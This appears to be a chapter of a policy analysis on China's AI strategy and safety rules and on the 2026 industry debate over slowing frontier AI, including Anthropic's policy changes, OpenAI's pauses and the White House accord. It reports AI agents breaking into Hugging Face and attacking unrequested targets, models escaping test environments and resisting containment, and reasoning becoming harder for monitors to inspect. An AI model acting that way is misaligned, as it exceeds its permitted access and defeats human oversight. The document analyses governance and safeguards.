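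### Surveillance research outside China

Researchers in the United States also produce much of the science behind surveillance. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, traced how papers on computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images, contribute to later patents. Nature published the final study in 2025. It covers more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*

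Nature Asia (2025) reports that the number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and that the United States and China produced far more of them than any other country. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. Many papers obscured this by calling people "objects".

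The fivefold rise partly reflects the growth of computer vision as a whole. Extracting data about people is also a broad category, which includes detecting pedestrians for driverless cars and noticing when a hospital patient has fallen. A patent doesn't show that anyone built the product, or who paid for the research behind it. So the study can't establish that governments or companies caused the emphasis on people, whereas the Chinese contract studies partly can. But the findings make it hard to blame surveillance technology on one-party rule alone, since American universities and companies, with different customers, did much of the same research.

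### AI Plus, subsidies and home-made chips

China's main current AI plan, "AI Plus", is mostly about using AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't specify how officials will measure adoption, and it sets no date for building AGI.

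The state's newest national funds put more money into chips than into AI companies. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), while the third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, nearly six times as much. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces had also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, while those with foreign chips got no discount.

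Chinese chips are generally slower than Nvidia's or use more electricity for the same work, so a company seeking only profit would often prefer to import. The subsidies can make Chinese chips cheaper to run. If a data centre would pay $100 million a year for electricity with Nvidia chips and $140 million with Chinese ones, halving the second bill brings it down to $70 million. American export controls, which began in October 2022, also push companies towards Chinese chips by making the best foreign ones scarce or their supply unpredictable. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Chinese policymakers have reason to pursue a fully self-reliant supply chain and to lower the cost of computing.

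### Why Chinese companies build cheap open models

A company that can't buy enough chips has to get more out of each one. One example is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text, and which ones it uses depends on the text. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

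Giving models away also helps Chinese labs reach foreign customers. A lab with few chips would struggle to serve millions of them, and many wouldn't want to send their data to China. If the lab publishes the model, customers can run it on their own computers, and factories can adapt it to their machines. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open models make AI cheap enough to use across Chinese factories, logistics and robotics, and that this use yields real-world data.

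Robotics suits China because robot companies there have suppliers and customers nearby, an advantage that has little to do with language models. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. AI Plus encourages more factories to buy robots.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described open models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, backed by state policy and capital. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for an American alternative and tougher controls, so it had reason to stress the state's role. The Chinese state does support open models, but many companies would probably have released them anyway. Meta gave away its Llama models without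 a state plan, and a challenger often gains users by undercutting the leader's price.

Companies also seem willing to stop releasing their models openly when doing so is no longer profitable. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. If the state closely controlled these decisions and mainly wanted to spread Chinese models abroad, it would presumably want the best ones released openly too.

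### Is China racing for superintelligence?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. He might well have trained much larger models with more chips, so Chinese labs' focus on efficiency doesn't prove that they lack ambition.

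Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes them as more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines. A Communist Party leadership meeting in April 2023 did call for attention to what is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean AI with general uses.

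Spending supports Chan's view. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, compared with Microsoft's roughly $170 billion in 2026. Chinese companies have lower costs and use their chips more carefully, but that is unlikely to make up for a single American rival spending more than nine times as much.

The state's chip policy is even stronger evidence. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Officials gave up computing power in the hope of later independence. They also let chips and money spread across many companies and provinces. A government trying to build superintelligence before its rival would take every good chip it could get and concentrate them in one or two labs.

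None of this rules out a secret programme, and Chinese officials have an interest in seeming less threatening than they are. The state might also change course if American models began to improve themselves very quickly, and a long-term plan for independent chips would help it in a later race. But the common claim that China is already racing for superintelligence fits the statements of a few founders much better than it fits government policy. An American slowdown would therefore put the United States at less of a disadvantage than the claim implies, at least while China's priorities stayed the same.

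### Whom the safety rules protect

China has regulated chatbots more closely than the United States has. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register any chatbot or similar service that they offer to the public and that could influence opinion. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Companies don't need to register models they use only for research or internally, so the process does little about a dangerous model that escapes before release.

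A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025, sets out how companies should test a service. They prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. They then test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

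The 31 risks include threats to the public and threats to the government. One group, on "core socialist values", lists harm to the country's image and calls to overthrow the state alongside terrorism and pornography. Others cover discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine, but none covers loss of control over AI. A regulator concerned only with users would keep the tests for privacy and bad medical advice, but would have no reason to stop a chatbot from discussing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

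Chinese rules on facial recognition also restrict businesses more than the state. Since June 2025, businesses have had to offer people another way to identify themselves in most cases, and nobody may install the technology in hotel rooms or public toilets. These limits protect people from companies and landlords, but the rules allow cameras in public places for public security and don't apply to research or to training algorithms. They would still largely allow the police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied.

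Other rules serve the public. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, which makes fraud harder, though it also helps officials trace criticism. In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed that companion chatbots remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and that a person take over when a user talks about suicide. The reminders would be more frequent than California's and would also cover adults.

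Courts provide another incentive for safety. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court holds the provider of a generative AI service liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary calls for more care from developers as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots. The state wants robots in factories and homes, but it has still made their failures more expensive for developers.

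There is no public total for Chinese spending on AI safety research, by the state or companies, so nobody can compare China's effort with Britain's £240 million for its institute or Anthropic's 6% of research compute. China's counterpart to the American and British institutes, founded in February 2025, is a network of existing universities and research bodies. Its members do serious work. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai lab with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable signs of the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

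### How little companies published

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the models had results available by release, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

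The companies may have tested many of these models privately, and registration requires tests whose results go to the regulator. The count also treats every release alike, so a small translation model lowers the percentage as much as a new flagship. SemiAnalysis didn't apply the same method to American companies, which makes 3.6% a poor basis for comparing the two countries. Still, a foreign company that downloaded one of these models usually had no published results from its developer to check. Private tests can meet the needs of regulators who care about politically unacceptable answers, but not those of outside researchers and customers.

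### Why safety is getting harder to neglect

Chinese companies began to publish more about safety in late 2026, and Thorbecke lists examples. Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests of severe risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to examine whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing it in stages.

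Moonshot's decision to make its own product less capable is better evidence that it takes a risk seriously than Tencent's long report, which Tencent can publish without giving up any sales. Alibaba's decision to keep its strongest model closed is harder to interpret, because it prevents misuse and also lets Alibaba charge for access.

On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risks. The policy sorts the company's unreleased models into three tiers and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models lists almost the same four risks, and "systemic risk" is the EU's term. The overlap suggests that DeepSeek had foreign regulators and customers in mind, though it may have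 arrived at its list independently, since many labs study these risks.

Export markets give Chinese companies a growing reason to care about safety. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, and recommended that the government find out where they are used. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over privacy, and South Korea suspended new downloads the next month. A company that fears more bans can use published tests to reassure buyers, much as in the race-to-the-top argument, but tests won't help much if foreign governments object to Chinese ownership itself.

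Incidents abroad probably matter too. Chinese labs publish their models on Hugging Face, so the break-in there by OpenAI's agents made the danger less theoretical for them. But there is little direct evidence that the break-in changed any Chinese company's decisions. Thorbecke gives more weight to the wider debate abroad and to pressure from Beijing.

That pressure is increasing. Officials recently announced plans for legislation covering AI's whole life cycle. The third version of the government's AI safety framework, published in September, explicitly includes loss of control, though the first version also mentioned that AI might become uncontrollable. The framework is guidance, but companies may expect parts of it to become law and prefer to adapt early. Most of the new company measures came within a few months of the framework and before any new law, so expected rules are a plausible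 cause. Embarrassment over SemiAnalysis's count, which Reuters reported in October, is another.

Thorbecke also thinks the Communist Party's interests favour safety, because a party obsessed with control has little reason to tolerate AI that nobody controls. This may make Beijing more willing to restrain its labs than a government that fears only falling behind. The same interest would lead officials to favour some kinds of safety work over others. Research that makes models obey their operators helps the party stay in power, and it could also protect everyone else from a loss of control. But research that helps people detect government propaganda or hide from facial recognition has no such official backing in China.

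## The call to slow down and the White House accord of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Less than seven months later, its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Commercial competition and rivalry with China influenced both decisions and the weak agreement that followed.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each. The company said the system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its safeguards failed to keep up with its models. The promise did not depend on what other labs did.

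The third version of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, has no such promise. Billy Perrigo reported in Time that Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it only recommends to the industry, and some of the strongest safeguards are now recommendations. In return, Anthropic promised to report regularly to the public on risk and to publish a schedule of safety goals.

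Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. It also admitted that nobody can yet test models well enough to say clearly when one has passed a danger threshold. Protecting the most dangerous models from theft by foreign states would probably take government help, which Washington wasn't offering.

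Critics argued that Anthropic kept the promise while it demanded little of the company and dropped it when it might soon apply. Chris Painter, the policy director of the evaluator METR, told Time that he could understand the change but worried that, without clear lines, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The new policy came out the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use of Claude, though a person familiar with the matter told CNN that the two were unrelated.

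The new rule turns an idea from the race models, that a developer with a lead can be cautious without falling behind, into company policy. But Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom be far enough ahead for the rule to apply.

Kaplan's explanation is unusually direct evidence that competition reduces safety commitments, because it comes from the company that had most to lose by admitting it. It is weaker evidence about greed, since a charity that believed its presence at the frontier made the world safer might have dropped the promise for the same reason. But without a close rival, Anthropic would not have had its main argument for the change.

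### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had made a similar promise. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, it would develop a model further only if safeguards kept the risk at "high" or below, on a scale that ended at "critical". On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, and in November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the changes it had made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to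 release.

The company mainly lost time, since it could use at least some of the chips for other work. Eleven days is a noticeable loss in a race where leads last a few months. But both pauses followed failures, and a company interested only in profit would also have had reason to stop, because another escape could have frightened customers and led to lawsuits and regulation.

### Amodei's three steps

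On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve model capabilities more slowly. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone significantly or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little in the extra time. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes that a delay of even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

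Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He also told other companies to act as if the incident had happened to them, since Anthropic and others had experienced milder incidents.

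The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order.

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
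3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the commitment on evaluators bound Anthropic immediately. Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but no limit on speed would be credible without someone to check it. Amodei made no commitment for his company in September on speed, the subject of the essay. This matches the February policy, under which Anthropic would restrain itself mainly when doing so would not harm it too much or when others did the same.

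### Altman, Musk and Trump reply

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours that labs needed to pace frontier AI development, and said his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The next day he added that pacing would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in American companies (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", but his reply did not commit xAI to any action (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

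The labs' leaders asked for government help with a slowdown, but President Trump, who had made winning the AI race his aim, refused. In the post that declared "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", he repeated that he would not stifle AI or slow it down, according to Mills.

### The race to the top

Altman's quick promise about evaluators is an example of what Amodei calls a race to the top. He explains the idea most fully in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. A race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible, then using "market-like forces" to spread them. Other labs can copy published safety techniques, and the public can oversee companies better if it has detailed accounts of the risks. Amodei denies that the term means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

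Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

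This claim comes from the person with most reason to believe it, but the history of scaling policies partly supports it. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But copying can also weaken a standard. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and ten months later Anthropic made its own commitment to pause depend on its rivals' position. Practices that barely slow development, such as publishing a policy or letting in outside evaluators, seem to have spread, while the promise to pause has weakened.

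### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

Some critics thought the labs wanted a slowdown because it would be profitable. Suppose two competing labs each take in 15 a year and spend 10 of it on research to keep up with each other, leaving each a profit of 5. If they agree to halve their research spending, neither falls behind and each makes a profit of 10. If only one cuts its spending, it may lose its customers. Labs motivated by greed would therefore make much the same request as labs motivated by fear, which is that they all be slowed down together.

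David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, who still advises him, makes this objection most often. He describes the frontier as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, an interview summary published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He argues that companies have a basic duty to make safe and predictable products, and that labs shouldn't demand relief from competition law or liability for doing so. He suspects the labs of bargaining with the government in the name of safety. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he advised them to slow down if they thought it necessary and ask for nothing in return. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the same accusation more bluntly, telling the labs to stop pretending that they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form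 a cartel".

People with different politics and backgrounds agreed. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leaders. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the companies wanted "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). But he also called coordination on safety a very hard problem.

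Smaller companies had some reason to be suspicious of how the government worked with large ones. In early August the White House had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to agree on a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials did not publish the framework and that smaller labs were unhappy. A company that helps write rules in private can favour requirements it already meets and a newcomer can't afford.

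Cheap open-weight models complicate the commercial argument because, as Mills points out, frontier labs have to stop customers from moving to them. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in July of not wanting that competition, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He objected to the idea that Chinese open models are tainted by theft of American companies' work, because that idea would discourage American developers from building on them. The coding company Cursor and the startup Thinking Machines, for example, had both further trained a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, on their own data.

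But open models are also the best reason to doubt that a slowdown would be profitable. Customers pay extra for Claude or ChatGPT because they are better than models anyone can download. On the British institute's cybersecurity tests, the best Chinese open models were only 4 to 7 months behind. If American labs paused for a year and Chinese developers did not, the advantage customers pay for could disappear. A cartel would therefore profit only if it could hold back open models too. Amodei's plan would partly do that by keeping American export controls on chips, so open models don't rule out a profitable slowdown.

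Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anyone who sincerely wanted competitors to agree would have to offer this, though critics can read it as an admission of commercial motive. A company can also profit from a true warning, as sunscreen makers do from the fact that sunlight causes cancer. Checking whether a warning about AI is true requires studying AI's risks, not the company's motives.

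Some evidence could still separate the two explanations:

- Labs that slow down have compute to spare. If safety is the aim, safety research should get much more than the 6% of research compute that Anthropic measured in July. If the aim is profit, most of the spare compute should go to paying customers.
- A lab worried about danger needs permission to agree on tests, thresholds and training speed. It doesn't need permission to discuss prices, customers or the terms on which it sells its models.
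- Rules meant to prevent catastrophe can exempt developers whose models are far from dangerous. Rules meant to protect incumbents would burden small developers most.
- A frightened company should sometimes slow down even when its rivals won't.

The labs' internal messages about the proposal would be better evidence than any of these, but they are not public.

### What the accord says

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the name Trump now prefers for AI. Chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Amodei of Anthropic signed for their companies, and Musk signed for xAI. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, while Altman presented new products at an OpenAI conference. OpenAI's training of its most capable models was still on hold when Brockman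 signed.

The roughly one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control and audit, as quoted and summarised in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
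2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord says that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, but that the companies will carry them out regardless.

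The demand that models not hack into other systems addresses a real problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. Outside auditors and board committees also give staff more people to report problems to.

However, the accord has no penalties, no deadlines and no limit on speed. It creates no legal duties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Each company picks its own auditor and does not have to publish the findings. The auditor checks only whether the company's controls are operating as intended, so a lab with weak controls that work as designed would pass. Amodei's evaluators would go further by examining the training itself.

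Mills also reports that some outsiders distrust the independent evaluators. Some evaluators have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. Models have also begun to reveal less about how they reach their answers, so even a fully independent auditor would have trouble checking thousands of agents in real time.

The accord makes every company responsible for its own technology. This is almost the opposite of what the September essay asked for, since Amodei argued that the labs could not safely choose their speed individually. Gan's race model gives a reason for concern about this approach, because labs in the model use part of any safety improvement to go faster.

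*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", while Sacks treated it as the solution and said the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. A company that cared only about profit could have signed it without much thought, because most of the signatories already did much of what it asks, and refusing would have meant quarrelling with the president just to save an auditor's fee.

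### The hotline with China

The same month, Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, and the White House announced a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei, who wants coordination with China alongside strict chip controls, applauded it in a footnote to his second essay.

A hotline can help with accidents that cross borders. If a group of American agents began to take over computers in China, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their own line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But a hotline doesn't verify anything or limit how fast anyone develops AI, and a government can decide not to call. Both countries gave up almost no strategic advantage by accepting the hotline, which probably made it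 easy to agree on.

The accord shows that the two rivals can cooperate when they fear the same accident. A president who saw AI purely as a contest might still want such an agreement, just as the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline during the Cold War while they kept building missiles.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time of Amodei's second essay. In that essay, he also revealed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had forced the delay and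 that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. This slows research only slightly. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did, the work researchers do in 14 days with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait delays progress by a little over two days.

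The table compares the main steps by what they probably cost, leaving aside what the companies said about them.

| Step | Who took it | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the call to pace | OpenAI, xAI | None by itself |
| Signing the accord | Six companies | Auditors' fees and staff time, if they comply |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Anthropic; OpenAI promised to | Some secrecy, and the risk of embarrassing findings |
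| 14-day wait before using a new model in research | Anthropic | A few days of progress per model |
| Pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks | OpenAI | Up to two weeks on the affected projects |
| Stopping frontier training for 11 days | OpenAI | Up to 11 days on its best models |
| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Nearly half of a three-month lead |

The six-week delay is the best evidence against the view that the call was only talk. Anthropic slowed down without an antitrust exemption or a promise from any competitor, as a frightened company should. But the delay could also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Model weights are among its most valuable assets, so even a company with no interest in public safety would spend time protecting them. The account of the delay comes from Amodei, and the embedded evaluators would be well placed to confirm it.

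It is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in February, when Kaplan doubted that it would help anybody if the company stopped alone. Perhaps the company thought it now had enough of a lead to apply its new rule. Perhaps Amodei wanted to persuade rivals by example, or had become more worried over the summer.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies reportedly held models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements might slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

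A lab that keeps a model unreleased gives up sales and profit. But if it kept using the model internally, it could speed up its own research, which is the process that alarmed Amodei. The industry would then appear to outsiders to be slowing down while the most dangerous part of its work accelerated.

Amodei's second essay proposes laws to deal with this, which would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. They would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people in charge, and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. These are only proposals, but a company that expected to escape its own rules could more easily have lobbied for a weak federal law that overrode state laws.

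### What stopped a stronger agreement

Competition law is an obstacle to an agreement among the labs. American courts are very strict about deals between competitors to limit output, and a deal to build weaker models or release them later would come close to that. Safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Even if the Justice Department chose not to sue the labs, customers or state attorneys general could.

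The government could remove the obstacle of competition law if it wanted to, though. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement under federal supervision. Congress could also write a narrow exemption. Trump brought together the heads of the main American labs and asked them to meet regularly about standards, but he did not ask them to agree on a pace of development. Competition law therefore explains why the labs made no agreement of their own in September, but much less about the accord.

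Investors probably limited what the labs were prepared to offer. According to Basu, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to make caution harder. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time from private investors, who also want a return. Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly despite its warnings of catastrophe, but warnings don't reduce next year's revenue the way a long delay would.

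Distrust of China ruled out a greater slowdown. Amodei will not support a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In his view, the labs can wait only as long as the American lead lasts, unless China slows down too. Trump rejects any slowdown. Without a foreign rival, Trump would have lacked his main public argument against limiting speed, and Amodei would probably have asked for a longer delay. Chinese policy favours wide adoption and self-sufficiency in chips over a sprint to superintelligence, which suggests that both men could have accepted a greater slowdown than they thought.

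But doubts about the risk, and about regulation itself, explain the accord's lack of penalties better than rivalry with China does. A fine for ignoring an auditor, or a duty to publish audit results, would hardly have slowed American labs. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks prefers to leave safety to product liability, and Constantin notes that strict European liability rules take effect on 9 December, but liability is a weak guard against catastrophe.

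People who doubt the danger have had weaker grounds since the summer, when models broke out of tests at several companies. In January, Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress, where calls for new restrictions on AI were already growing, according to Lotz. Any bill they pass will need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
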